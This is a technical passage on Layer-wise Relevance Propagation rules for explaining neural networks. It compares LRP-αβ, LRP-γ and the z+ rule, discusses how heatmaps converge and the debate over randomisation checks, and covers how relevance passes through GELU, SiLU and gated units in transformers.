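Here z_ij⁺ is the contribution when it is positive, and z_ij⁻ is its absolute value when it is negative; each is zero otherwise. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign before β and required α + β = 1, so their α = 2 and β = −1 give the same rule as α = 2 and β = 1 in most later papers. Copying parameters between papers or software packages without checking the convention can therefore produce a different rule.

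Each neuron sends messages whose absolute values sum to (α + β)·|R_j|, so the absolute sum of relevance grows by at most a factor of α + β per layer. For α = 2 and β = 1 the limit is 3, and the worked network reaches it in both steps, going from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.9. LRP-0 is the special case in which every neuron has its own α = P_j / z_j and β = N_j / z_j. Fixing α = 2 and β = 1 therefore treats every neuron as if its cancellation ratio were 3.

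That is an improvement for a neuron with a ratio of 59, but it distorts the relevance when a neuron has hardly any cancellation. If the worked network's output were 3h1 − 0.01h2, the output at (1, 1) would be 2.99, with h2 lowering it by 0.01. LRP-αβ would still give h2 a relevance of −2.99, because the inputs with negative contributions together always receive −β times R_j, however small those contributions are.

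The rule also breaks conservation at neurons that have no negative contributions. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, point out that the literature leaves this case implicit. Software typically drops the undefined β term, and with α = 2 the neuron then passes on twice the relevance it holds. They fix this by giving all of a neuron's relevance to whichever group of contributions exists, positive or negative.

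### LRP-γ

LRP-γ adds extra weight to positive connections:

R_i←j = R_j · x_i(w_ij + γ·w_ij⁺) / Σ_k x_k(w_kj + γ·w_kj⁺)

where w⁺ keeps positive weights and replaces negative ones with zero. If the inputs to the neuron are non-negative, this multiplies every positive contribution by 1 + γ. The absolute sum then grows at neuron j by a factor of

((1 + γ)P_j + N_j) / ((1 + γ)P_j − N_j)

An active ReLU neuron without a bias has N_j < P_j, so the factor is less than (2 + γ) / γ = 1 + 2/γ. For γ = 0.25 the limit is 9. In the worked network, relevances grow by factors of 7.8 at the output and 3.3 in the hidden layer.

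LRP-γ preserves the network's own proportions better than LRP-αβ does. In the modified network with 3h1 − 0.01h2, it assigns h2 about −0.008, close to the true contribution of −0.01. However, it gives negative evidence less weight at every layer. With γ = 0.25, a negative contribution has 80% of the weight of a positive one of the same size. Raising γ tightens the limit on growth and discounts negative evidence further.

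Growth can exceed the limit of 1 + 2/γ if a positive bias keeps a neuron active when N_j exceeds P_j. Negative activations are a bigger problem, because a negative weight times a negative activation gives a positive contribution that γ does not boost.

### Positive-only and absolute-value sharing

As γ goes to infinity, LRP-γ turns into the z+ rule, which is also LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0:

R_i←j = R_j · z_ij⁺ / P_j

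The fractions are non-negative and add up to 1, so the absolute sum cannot grow. In the worked network, h1 receives all of the output's relevance and passes all of it to x1. The result, (0.1, 0), omits the negative evidence from x2.

Sharing by absolute size prevents growth in the same way:

R_i←j = R_j · |z_ij| / (P_j + N_j)

This rule does give x2 a share, but with the wrong sign.

Several of these rules assign relevance with the wrong sign when the score is negative. At x = (1, 1.02) the worked network's output is −0.194. The z+ rule assigns all of it to x1, the input that was raising the score. LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 gives −0.97 to x1 and 0.776 to x2, the reverse of the signs under LRP-0. LRP-0 gets the signs right because it divides by z_j, which is negative here, while the other two rules divide by P_j or N_j, which are always positive. Using LRP-0 for the output neuron alone fixes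 the problem, because hidden ReLU neurons with a negative pre-activation have no relevance to pass on.

### What recent theory adds

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* gives bounds on the relevances for LRP-αβ and LRP-γ that don't depend on the size of the weights. In the notation used here, its bound on the absolute sum for LRP-αβ after n layers is 2^(n−1) · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)^(n−1) times the output. With β = 1 and ten layers, this is 786,432 times the output. Multiplying the per-layer limit of α + β = 3 across the ten layers is simpler and gives a tighter bound of 3^10 = 59,049 times the output.

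For LRP-γ, the paper assumes that γ is greater than 1 and that N_j is less than √γ · P_j at every neuron. Active ReLU neurons without biases always meet this condition. With γ = 100 and ten layers, the published bound is about 1,600 times the output. Under the same condition, the growth factor above gives about 7.3, and the stronger condition N_j < P_j gives 1.02^10, or about 1.22. The large published constants therefore don't imply large relevances.

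The paper's experiments also show that limiting growth does not always make the pattern of an explanation more stable. They compare the average explanation of an image over one set of random colour changes with the average over another set. On ResNet-50, an image classifier with residual connections, the distance between two averages of 25 explanations was 193 times larger for the squared gradient than for LRP-αβ with β = 1. Scaling each average to unit length reduced the ratio to 0.9, so most of the difference was in the size of the numbers, and the LRP pattern was no more stable than the gradient's. With β = 0, which is the z+ rule, the scaled ratio was 2.1, so the LRP pattern was more stable.

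Gibaru and Nyiri place most of these rules in one framework. They treat relevance as a conserved flow along the network's connections. The forward pass supplies a reference flow, such as the signed contributions for LRP-0 or the positive contributions for z+. They prove that the LRP rule is the only conserving flow that splits relevance at every neuron in the same proportions as the reference, which makes its relative entropy to the reference zero. (For signed references they need an extra constraint on the signs, because the usual formula for relative entropy can become negative.)

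A flow with exactly the right proportions exists whenever the denominators are nonzero, so the minimisation never has to compromise between goals. Under the theorem, choosing a rule amounts to choosing a reference. Gibaru and Nyiri say that the theorem doesn't show which reference to use or guarantee a faithful explanation.

Their framework does suggest rules whose multiples vary from neuron to neuron. One version gives the positive group a multiple equal to the neuron's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer, and gives the remainder to the negative group. It had the highest faithfulness score of the rules they tested on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent image classifier. In a ReLU network, however, both multiples lie between 0 and 1, so every relevance has the sign of the output, which is also the drawback of sharing by absolute size.

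Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to VGG-16's input changed the LRP-0 explanation by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules.

### Products of non-negative matrices

Removing negative shares stops relevance from growing, but in deep networks it can make explanations almost independent of the later layers, including the layer that chooses between classes. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found this problem in many such methods in *When Explanations Lie*.

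Their argument starts from the matrix form of LRP, in which each column lists how one neuron splits its relevance. A full backward pass multiplies one such matrix per layer. Under the z+ rule, no matrix has a negative entry. Each column of the product of two such matrices is therefore a non-negative mixture of the left-hand matrix's columns, and lies inside the cone they span. The cone narrows with each further multiplication, until all the columns point in nearly the same direction.

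A matrix whose columns all point in one direction has rank one and can be written as C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are vectors (this γ is unrelated to LRP-γ). Multiplying C by any relevance vector v gives a multiple of c. The later layers determine v, so they can change the scale or overall sign of the explanation but not its pattern.

A stack of five copies of the worked network's hidden layer shows how signed and unsigned sharing differ. With inputs of (1, 1), every layer outputs (1, 1). If one of the two top neurons starts with a relevance of 1, sharing by absolute size sends 0.6 to one neuron below and 0.4 to the other. The split is 0.52 to 0.48 after two layers and 0.50016 to 0.49984 after five, and starting from the other top neuron gives almost exactly the same explanation. LRP-0, which keeps the signs, produces 1,563 and −1,562 after five layers, and starting from the other neuron swaps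 them. Each layer multiplies the difference between the two neurons' relevances by 5 under signed sharing and divides it by 5 under unsigned sharing.

The theorem has exceptions. Under z+ in this tiny stack, the columns stay at right angles and never merge because each neuron has just one positive contribution. In convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image, distant positions merge more slowly than in dense layers. Filters that cover a single pixel merge only the channels at that pixel.

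Sixt and colleagues ran three tests on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network, with 200 images for each:

- They explained the correct class and a randomly chosen class for the same image, and compared the heatmaps with SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images.
- They replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Adebayo and colleagues had proposed this check in 2018.
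- They kept the trained weights, started the backward pass from two random relevance vectors, and measured the cosine similarity between the results. A value of 1 means the same pattern.

For the methods that converged, the heatmaps for the correct and the random class had an SSIM close to 1, and they stayed similar even when some convolutional layers had random weights. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8 on the class comparison. In the cosine test, every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99. For the z+ rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

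The proof covers the z+ rule, and its argument extends to absolute-value sharing, which also uses non-negative matrices. It does not cover LRP-αβ with positive β, which Sixt and colleagues tested experimentally. With α = 2 and β = 1, the rule still converged, so having some negative shares is not enough to prevent convergence. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less strongly on VGG-16, but its heatmaps were noisy. LRP-0 avoids convergence because it equals Gradient × Input in these networks. Sixt and colleagues did not test LRP-γ, but it approaches z+ as γ grows, so large values of γ probably cause the same problem.

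They suggest that researchers overlooked this for years partly because the standard image datasets show one object per picture. If a photograph contains only a cat, a heatmap of the most prominent object looks like an explanation of "cat".

### The dispute over randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) challenged the weight-randomisation check in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* and its supplement. Their first objection is that a method returning fresh random noise each time would do very well on the check. They prove that, among explanations whose versions before and after randomisation are not negatively correlated, SSIM is bounded most tightly when the correlation is zero. The same holds for rank correlation, and replacing similarity with a normalised squared distance doesn't fix the problem.

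They found a hint of this in real methods. Two unrelated heatmaps that each average zero have a normalised squared distance of 2. The gradient and Integrated Gradients, which both do well in randomisation tests, came close to 2.

Their other objection is that randomising the top of a network does not change the activations further down, and large activations tend to dominate whatever the weights above them are. Binder and colleagues quantify this for two groups of inputs to a neuron with random weights, where every activation in one group is at least K times as large as any in the other. For groups of equal size and K = 10, the chance that the small activations contribute more, given that the large ones contribute positively, is at most about 3%. Some similarity between the heatmaps before and after randomisation is therefore to be expected.

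These objections undermine the check as a way to rank methods, because a large change after randomisation may come from noise, and a small change may come from activations that are the same.

Most of the case against positive-only rules still holds, because it doesn't depend on random weights. The convergence theorem applies to the trained network's own matrices, and the cosine test and the comparison between classes also use the trained weights. In one photograph of a cat and a dog, VGG-16's z+ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable. Noise could have made these heatmaps differ, but it can't account for their similarity. Strong activations may explain why both highlight the same places, but a heatmap that is the same for both classes can't explain why the network preferred one of them.

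The z+ rule can still help find the parts of an image that a network responds to. Sixt and colleagues accept this for some applications, such as brain scans in which the whole organ is affected and there is little conflicting evidence. *Value bounds* presents the rule's independence from the size of the weights as robustness, and uses it to explain why LRP reacts so little to randomisation. Whether this independence is a strength depends on whether the user wants to know where the network found features or why it chose a class.

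### Different rules at different depths

Practitioners usually combine rules, which is called composite LRP. Samek and colleagues recommend using LRP-0 only near the output. For images, Nyiri and Gibaru report that practitioners usually use LRP-ε or LRP-γ in the higher layers and LRP-γ in the lower ones, where a smoother result is easier to read.

This helps because the growth limits multiply from layer to layer. A signed rule in one or two top layers can amplify relevance only a few times, while a positive-leaning rule limits its growth in the many layers below. In the worked network, LRP-0 at the output gives 3 to h1 and −2.9 to h2. The z+ rule then passes these values unchanged to x1 and x2, so the input relevances have the correct signs and an absolute sum of 5.9 instead of 29.5.

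Composite rules only partly solve the convergence problem. Sixt and colleagues tested LRP-0 in the dense layers followed by LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, which has three dense layers at the top, randomising the weights mostly brightened or dimmed whole areas of the heatmaps, while the fine detail within each area stayed the same. The relevance vectors started to converge as soon as the rule switched to LRP-αβ. On ResNet-50, which has a single dense layer, the combination did not prevent convergence across the whole image.

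Contrastive LRP subtracts an explanation of all the other classes from the explanation of the chosen one. This makes the result more specific to the chosen class, but both explanations still come from the same converging product of matrices.

### Keeping both signs in every layer

*Relative Attributing Propagation*, from 2019, keeps both positive and negative values throughout the network. It ranks neurons by how strongly they influence the layer above, then assigns positive values to the influential ones and negative values to the rest while conserving the total. A negative value therefore marks an input as irrelevant, whereas under LRP-0 it marks evidence against the output. Sixt and colleagues did not test this method.

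Nyiri and Gibaru's Relative LRP (2025) keeps the usual signs and removes the denominator. If M_j is the number of inputs to neuron j, a dense layer uses

R_i←j = z_ij · R_j / M_j

Small pre-activations can't inflate a message, and there is no parameter to tune. In the worked network the result is (0.37, −0.3675), which has the same proportions as the LRP-0 result. Messages through a ReLU neuron also shrink smoothly as the neuron switches off. On altered MNIST digits, keeping only the 5% of pixels with the largest absolute relevance was enough for over 98% accuracy in every class.

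The rule gives up conservation. Nyiri and Gibaru say it still holds up to a multiplicative factor, but the factor changes with the input. At (1, 1) the relevances add up to 0.0025, which is 0.025 times the output. At (1, 1.02) they add up to 0.024 while the output is −0.194, so the factor is negative. Any nonzero sum equals the output times some factor, so this condition is very weak. Dropping the denominator also gives extra weight to paths through highly active neurons. Where a residual connection joins two branches, the method has to rescale them to matching totals, which brings back division by a sum that may be small. Nyiri and Gibaru returned to exact conservation in their 2026 paper.

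Zimmermann and Loho separate the signs before the backward pass begins. They rewrite a trained ReLU network f as the difference of two networks, g − h, in which no weight is negative. Increasing any input to such a network can never lower its output, so both are monotone. The construction rests on the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

and carries two non-negative numbers, a⁺ and a⁻, in place of each activation. The positive weights pass a⁺ to the next a⁺ and a⁻ to the next a⁻, while the negative weights swap them. At (1, 1), each hidden neuron of the worked network holds 3 and 2 instead of 1. The output neuron holds 14.8 and 14.7, whose difference is 0.1.

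The decomposition moves cancellation into the forward pass, where it causes the same growth. In a stack of the worked network's hidden layers, both numbers in the pair grow about fivefold per layer, while their difference stays at 1. After ten layers they are 4,882,813 and 4,882,812, close to the size at which single precision can no longer represent a difference of 1. Zimmermann and Loho report that activations tend to explode in deep networks for this reason. They use double precision, shrink the activations when any value exceeds 10, and correct each pair so that its difference matches the original activation.

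The gradients of g and h explode too, so the method subtracts an offset at each layer. One test on VGG16 measured how often the highest value from a gradient-based version fell on the object. This happened for 40% of images without the offset and 96% with the offset at its best setting, compared with 46% for a random heatmap. With the offset at its maximum, where the method reduces to a multiple of the ordinary gradient, the figure was 90%.

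SplitLRP, the LRP version of the method, applies LRP-ε with a tiny ε to the pair of networks. Because nothing cancels, the choice of ε hardly matters. It produces one map for each stream, and subtracting one from the other gives a combined map with both signs. On VGG16, the positive map's peak fell on the object in 87% of images, against 68% for LRP-γ at the input. SplitLRP did worse at identifying the pixels the network relies on. Removing its highest-ranked 5% of pixels lowered the class score less than removing random pixels did. On ResNet18, SplitLRP did worse than LRP-γ on both measures, and its peak fell on the object in 59% of images, against 85% for LRP-γ.

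Convergence may be part of the reason. SplitLRP multiplies non-negative matrices, so the argument of Sixt and colleagues applies to it. Subtracting two maps that each have a fixed pattern cannot restore the influence of the later layers. The VGG16 result came from a late convolutional layer, after a short backward pass, while the ResNet18 result came from the first convolution, after relevance had passed through almost the entire network.

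## ReLU, GELU and other activation functions

LRP-0 splits a neuron's relevance in proportion to the contributions to its pre-activation z_j, but the neuron outputs its activation, x_j = g(z_j). Bach and colleagues proposed the rule with ReLU and tanh in mind. Tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Both functions are zero at zero and never decrease. Bach and colleagues argued informally that, for functions with these two properties, the contributions to z_j remain a sensible measure of each input's share in x_j. GELU and SiLU, which are common in language models, are also zero at zero but decrease over part of their input range.

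In the recursion for LRP multipliers, the ratio x_j / z_j replaces the slope g′(z_j) used in the chain rule. If g is smooth and zero at zero, the ratio approaches the slope of g at zero as z_j approaches zero, so it stays finite. If g also never decreases, x_j and z_j cannot have opposite signs. Neither the ratio nor the slope is then ever negative, so they never indicate opposite directions for the neuron's response.

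| Function | Value at 0 | Ever decreases? | x/z at z = 0.01 | x/z at z = 1 | x/z at z = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| tanh | 0 | no | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GELU | 0 | yes | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| SiLU | 0 | yes | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | no | 50 | 0.73 | −0.27 |

The sigmoid breaks the rule most visibly. Near zero, the ratio of its output to its pre-activation is very large and changes sign, so a tiny change in the pre-activation can reverse every message the neuron sends. This happens because the sigmoid equals 0.5 + 0.5·tanh(z/2), and the constant 0.5 does not come from the inputs. The tanh term has both of the properties that Bach and colleagues named, and its ratio near zero is only 0.25. Treating the 0.5 as a bias therefore removes the instability, but the bias then absorbs relevance, and the inputs no longer receive the full total.

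With tanh, the ratio is well behaved but differs greatly from the slope. At z = 3 the activation is 0.995 and the ratio is 0.33, but the slope is only 0.01 because the curve has flattened out. Gradient × Input would pass back about 3% of such a neuron's relevance, while LRP-0 passes back all of it. The claim by Bach and colleagues that LRP is more general than a derivative is right in this case, because a neuron can be decisive for the output and yet barely respond to a small change in its input.

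### Two backward rules for GELU

GELU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1:

GELU(z) = z·Φ(z)

GELU outputs x = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below z. The ratio x/z is therefore Φ(z), which is always positive and rises smoothly from almost 0 for very negative z to almost 1 for very positive z. Near z = 0 it is about one half, so LRP-0 has no small-denominator problem with GELU, because the z_j in the denominator cancels the z_j in the activation, as it does with ReLU.

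A backward pass can cross the GELU in two ways. The identity rule hands the relevance of x_j to z_j unchanged. Gradient × Input uses the slope of the curve, which is Φ(z) + z·φ(z), where φ is the bell-shaped density of the normal distribution. Multiplying the slope by z and dividing by GELU(z) gives the factor by which Gradient × Input changes the relevance on the way through:

1 + z·φ(z) / Φ(z)

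| z | GELU(z) | Ratio Φ(z) | Slope | Identity rule | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.954 | 0.977 | 1.085 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 1.083 | 1 | 1.29 |
| −0.5 | −0.154 | 0.309 | 0.133 | 1 | 0.43 |
| −1 | −0.159 | 0.159 | −0.083 | 1 | −0.53 |
| −2 | −0.046 | 0.023 | −0.085 | 1 | −3.75 |

The last two columns show the factor by which each method multiplies the relevance. For positive z, the Gradient × Input factor never exceeds 1.30. For negative z, it crosses zero at about z = −0.75, where GELU has its minimum, and then falls roughly like −z² as z becomes more negative.

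If GELU replaces ReLU in the two-layer worked network, both pre-activations at x = (1, 1) are 1, so both hidden neurons have the value 0.841 and the output is 0.0841. With the identity rule, the inputs receive 12.45 and −12.37, which add up to the output. Gradient × Input gives 16.03 and −15.93, which add up to 0.108, or 29% more than the output. Here both neurons have the same error factor, so rescaling the heatmap would remove the error. In general, each neuron has its own pre-activation and therefore its own factor, so the pattern of the heatmap changes too.

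Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, chose the identity rule when they adapted LRP to transformers. They argued that an elementwise function has one input and one output, so all of the output's relevance must go to that input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* also used the rule in 2025 for BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3 models, and Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, applied it to the GELUs of vision transformers.

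According to *A Close Look*, some earlier LRP software for transformers had rules for the attention blocks but none for the activation functions between them. These rules are easy to omit because most implementations now build on ordinary gradient software. LXT, the library that accompanies AttnLRP, comes with a warning that the gradient matches LRP-ε only for linear operations and that users must replace nonlinear ones. If a user forgets to replace a GELU, the software still produces a heatmap, but the heatmap includes the factors from the last column of the table.

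The software computes z·Φ(z) as usual but detaches Φ(z), treating it as a constant during the backward pass. The derivative of the layer is then Φ(z) instead of Φ(z) + z·φ(z). Multiplying the modified gradient by the activations gives the relevances of the identity rule.

### Why ReLU escapes

The two backward rules give the same result for ReLU because doubling a positive z doubles ReLU(z), so the slope equals the ratio ReLU(z)/z. They also agree for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, because its output scales with its input in the same way.

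GELU's output is not proportional to its input. Doubling z from 1 to 2 multiplies the output by 2.32. The Gradient × Input factor measures this departure from proportionality. At z = 1 the factor is 1.29, so increasing z by 1% increases the output by 1.29%.

The Taylor expansion gives another view of the gap. Achtibat and colleagues write each operation as its slope times its input plus a remainder, which they treat as a bias. For GELU expanded at z itself, the remainder is

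GELU(z) − z·(Φ(z) + z·φ(z)) = −z²·φ(z)

At z = 1, the slope term is 1.083 and the remainder is −0.242, which sum to 0.841. The identity rule assigns both terms to z, while Gradient × Input assigns only the slope term and drops the remainder.

The remainder, z²·φ(z), is small in absolute terms. Its maximum is about 0.294, at z ≈ ±1.41, so the two rules differ by at most 0.294 times the neuron's multiplier. The factor of −3.75 at z = −2 applies to an activation of only −0.046. If the neuron's multiplier is 1, the identity rule passes back −0.046 and Gradient × Input passes back 0.170. The gap at one neuron has little effect, but the gaps across a layer of thousands of neurons can have a larger one, because each gap has the sign of its neuron's multiplier and gaps with the same sign add up.

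The case for the identity rule is weaker for functions whose output is nonzero when their input is zero. Achtibat and colleagues apply the rule to every elementwise function, which would include the sigmoid. But for softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into positive weights summing to 1, they argue that a decomposition should contain a bias term because the output is nonzero when all the inputs are zero. With two scores, softmax is the sigmoid of their difference, so the same function gets a bias term when treated as softmax but not when treated as a sigmoid.

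The single-input argument for ignoring activation functions also fails for operations with two inputs. Zimmermann and Loho note that LRP ignores activation functions in the backward pass, and conclude that the maximum operations in their pair of non-negative networks need no special treatment. But the maximum of 2 and 3 is determined by the 3. If the relevance stays in the stream that held the 2, it goes to inputs that did not determine the result.

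### What the identity rule hides

The ratio g(z)/z is the slope of the straight line from the origin to (z, g(z)). It gives the neuron's average response between zero and z, whereas the derivative gives the response at z. For an increasing function, the two have the same sign. GELU decreases as z rises from very negative values to −0.75, so the two have opposite signs there.

Suppose a GELU neuron has z = −1, an activation of −0.159 and a multiplier of 1, so any change in the activation changes the output by the same amount. The identity rule gives z a multiplier of 0.159, which suggests that raising z would raise the output. Raising z slightly from −1 lowers the output, because the slope of GELU there is −0.083, although raising z all the way to zero raises the output by 0.159.

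Now let the pre-activation of −1 consist of two contributions, 1 from input A and −2 from input B. Removing an input and recomputing the neuron gives a check on both rules:

| Input | Contribution | Identity rule | Gradient × Input | Effect on the output of having the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.159 | −0.083 | −0.113 |
| B | −2 | −0.317 | 0.167 | −1 |

Without A, the pre-activation would be −2 and the activation −0.046, so A lowers the output by 0.113. Without B, the pre-activation would be 1 and the activation 0.841, so B lowers the output by exactly 1. Both should therefore get negative relevance. The identity rule gets the sign right for B and wrong for A, while Gradient × Input does the opposite. No rule that shares a neuron's relevance in proportion to its inputs' contributions, as LRP-0 does, could get both signs right, because A and B have contributions of opposite sign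 and so always get shares of opposite sign.

The identity rule makes the less serious error in this example, since B matters almost nine times as much as A. It is harder to establish whether this is usually true in a trained network. *A Close Look* compares LRP with Gradient × Input on language models, but the two methods also treat normalisation layers and attention differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the activation function.

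GELU has a modest advantage over ReLU because it is smooth. With GELU and the identity rule, the messages through a neuron fade gradually as it switches off, much as they do under LRP-ε in a ReLU network. This does not remove all the noise from shattered gradients. In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues found pronounced noise of this kind in vision transformers, which commonly use GELU, but saw none in language models. They therefore used LRP-γ on the linear layers of vision transformers and LRP-ε everywhere else.

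### Negative inputs and LRP-γ

Activation functions with negative outputs cause a second problem in the next layer. LRP-γ and the z+ rule treat a positive weight as a sign of a positive contribution, which is correct only if the activation it multiplies is not negative. LRP-0 and LRP-ε do not depend on the signs of a layer's inputs.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs with activations −1 and −2 and weights 1 and −1. Their contributions are −1 and 2, so z is 1. LRP-γ multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ, which here enlarges the negative contribution. The denominator becomes −(1 + γ) + 2 = 1 − γ, which is zero at γ = 1 even though z is 1.

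| γ | Share of input 1 | Share of input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | −1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | −1.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.9 | −19 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 21 | −20 |
| very large | 1 | 0 |

In a ReLU network, γ limits the growth of relevance at a neuron to 1 + 2/γ. Here that limit no longer applies, and γ increases the growth instead. The inputs' shares of the relevance change sign between γ = 0.9 and γ = 1.1, and for very large γ the rule assigns all the relevance to the one input that was lowering the neuron's value.

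All the shares in the table add up to 1. Nishankar and colleagues write LRP-γ in this form, regardless of the input's sign, and state that it conserves relevance for every value of γ. They conclude that γ affects a heatmap's appearance and balance of signs but not its validity. The conservation claim is arithmetically correct except where the denominator is zero. The conclusion is too strong, because the rows for 0.9 and 1.1 both conserve relevance yet completely contradict each other.

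The problem can also occur with a small γ. With activations of −1 and −1.25 and the same weights, z is 0.25 and the denominator is zero at γ = 0.25, the value Nishankar and colleagues use for most layers. They had to lower γ to 0.05 for the deep convolutional layers of EfficientViT, an image classifier. Signed inputs could be one reason, but other properties of those layers could also explain it.

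Most large negative inputs to a transformer's linear layers come from layer normalisation and the residual stream, rather than from the activation function. GELU never goes below −0.170 and SiLU never below −0.278, so a linear layer that follows one of them receives no large negative inputs, although many small ones can still add up. Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean, so some of its outputs are negative before the learned scale and shift, unless all are zero. The residual stream, the running sum to which each transformer block adds its output, can also contain values of either sign. LRP-γ is most vulnerable in the linear layers that take their input from these two sources.

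### Two versions of the z+ rule

The z+ rule appears in the literature in two forms. One keeps the positive part of each contribution, (x_i·w_ij)⁺. The other keeps the positive part of each weight and multiplies it by the activation, x_i·w_ij⁺. They agree for non-negative activations, which is the case that the rule's Taylor derivation assumes. For negative ones they select opposite sets of connections:

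| Activation | Weight | Contribution | (x·w)⁺ | x·w⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive | keeps it | keeps it |
| positive | negative | negative | drops it | drops it |
| negative | positive | negative | drops it | keeps it |
| negative | negative | positive | keeps it | drops it |

In the example with activations of −1 and −2, the first form gives the two inputs shares of 0 and 1, while the second gives them shares of 1 and 0.

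Software differs on this point. According to the documentation of Zennit, a PyTorch library for LRP, the original z+ rule considered only positive inputs, while Zennit's version is LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0, which separates contributions by their actual sign. A user of Captum, another PyTorch attribution library, reported on GitHub that Captum's rule for the same parameters removes only the negative weights and so computes the second form. The user was explaining a ResNet50, which uses ReLU, so the two forms should differ mainly where a layer receives signed values, as the first convolution does when an average colour is subtracted from the pixels.

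The choice matters in far more places in a transformer. Nishankar and colleagues use the weight-based form to pass relevance through patch merging, which combines four neighbouring patches into one. They describe this form as distributing relevance according to positive contributions, but with signed activations only the other form does that.

### Keeping only the positive contributions

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, were among the first to address GELU directly. They start from a version of LRP that uses only the positive parts of activations and weights, x_i⁺·w_ij⁺. This version ignores negative activations, so it divides zero by zero in the example above, where both activations are negative. Chefer and colleagues instead select, for each neuron, the connections whose contribution x_i·w_ij is at least zero, and share the relevance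 among them in proportion to their contributions.

The filter is the contribution-based form of the z+ rule, so it cannot enlarge relevance at a linear layer. Like z+, it also tends to give nearly the same pattern for every class. Chefer and colleagues reduce this problem in their final maps by multiplying the relevance in each attention layer by the gradient of the chosen class score.

A rule that mishandles negative sums does harm only at the output of a ReLU network, but with signed activations it can do harm in every layer, because neurons with negative values also carry relevance. For example, a linear neuron with contributions of 1 and −2 has a value of −1 and, if its multiplier is 1, a relevance of −1. LRP-0 returns the contributions, 1 and −2. The filter keeps only the positive contribution, so it gives −1 to the first input and nothing to the second. This attributes the neuron's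 negative value to the input that raised it. If all the contributions are negative, the filter selects none of them and the relevance disappears.

Song, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, adopt the same filter for language models, arguing that LRP assumes non-negative activation functions and is incompatible with functions such as GELU. This is true of the z+ rule in the form that Chefer and colleagues started from, but not of LRP in general. One of the two activation functions that Bach and colleagues named in 2015 was tanh, whose output is negative for negative inputs, and LRP-0 with the identity rule handles GELU without dropping anything. AttnLRP, also from 2024, uses this combination with a small ε in the denominator.

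### A sign-aware LRP-γ

Using the sign of the contribution instead of the sign of the weight fixes the instability of LRP-γ. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) describes a generalised rule of this kind. It splits each activation and each weight into its positive and negative part and chooses which products to enlarge according to the sign of z_j. If z_j is negative, the rule enlarges the negative contributions, which are the products whose activation and weight have opposite signs. If z_j is positive, it enlarges the positive contributions, whose activation and weight have the same sign.

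The rule applies a factor of 1 + γ to every contribution that has the same sign as the sum, which always moves the denominator away from zero. For a positive z_j with positive contributions totalling P_j and negative ones totalling N_j in size, the denominator is (1 + γ)·P_j − N_j, which is larger than z_j. Growth is therefore again limited to 1 + 2/γ for neurons of either sign, as long as there is no bias.

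| γ | Plain LRP-γ | Sign-aware LRP-γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.67, 2.67 | −0.67, 1.67 |
| 0.9 | −19, 20 | −0.36, 1.36 |
| 1.1 | 21, −20 | −0.31, 1.31 |
| very large | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The table uses the earlier example, with contributions of −1 and 2. The sign-aware shares change slowly with γ and have the same signs as the contributions.

Both forms are called LRP-γ. Zennit lists its Gamma rule as the generalised version. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, which documents a library for the Julia language, gives the plain formula with a default γ of 0.25. Two people who apply LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 to the same transformer can therefore get different heatmaps, because the two forms differ at layers with signed inputs. On a ReLU network, the two forms agree wherever the inputs are non-negative.

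Even the sign-aware rule gives less weight to contributions that oppose the sum at a neuron than to those that agree with it. In a network with signed activations, the contributions that agree with the sum don't necessarily favour the output, so the rule can discount evidence that does.

### SiLU and gated units

SiLU, which many language models use, replaces Φ(z) with the sigmoid σ(z), so that SiLU(z) = z·σ(z). It behaves like GELU but has a wider dip, with a minimum of −0.278 at z ≈ −1.28. Its Gradient × Input factor is 1 + z·(1 − σ(z)), which is 1.27 at z = 1, 0.27 at z = −1 and −0.76 at z = −2. LXT treats SiLU like GELU, applying LRP-ε to the linear layers before and after it and the identity rule to SiLU itself.

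Llama models use gated units, which compute two separate sums u and v from the same inputs and output SiLU(u)·v. Bach and colleagues' framework does not cover these units because their output is not a function of a single sum. Plain Gradient × Input overcounts here. The derivative of a product a·b with respect to each factor is the other factor, so each factor receives the full value a·b and the total is twice the product. For u = 1 and v = 2, the unit's output is 1.46. Gradient × Input assigns 1.46 to v and 1.86 to u, for a total of 3.32, which is 2.27 times the output.

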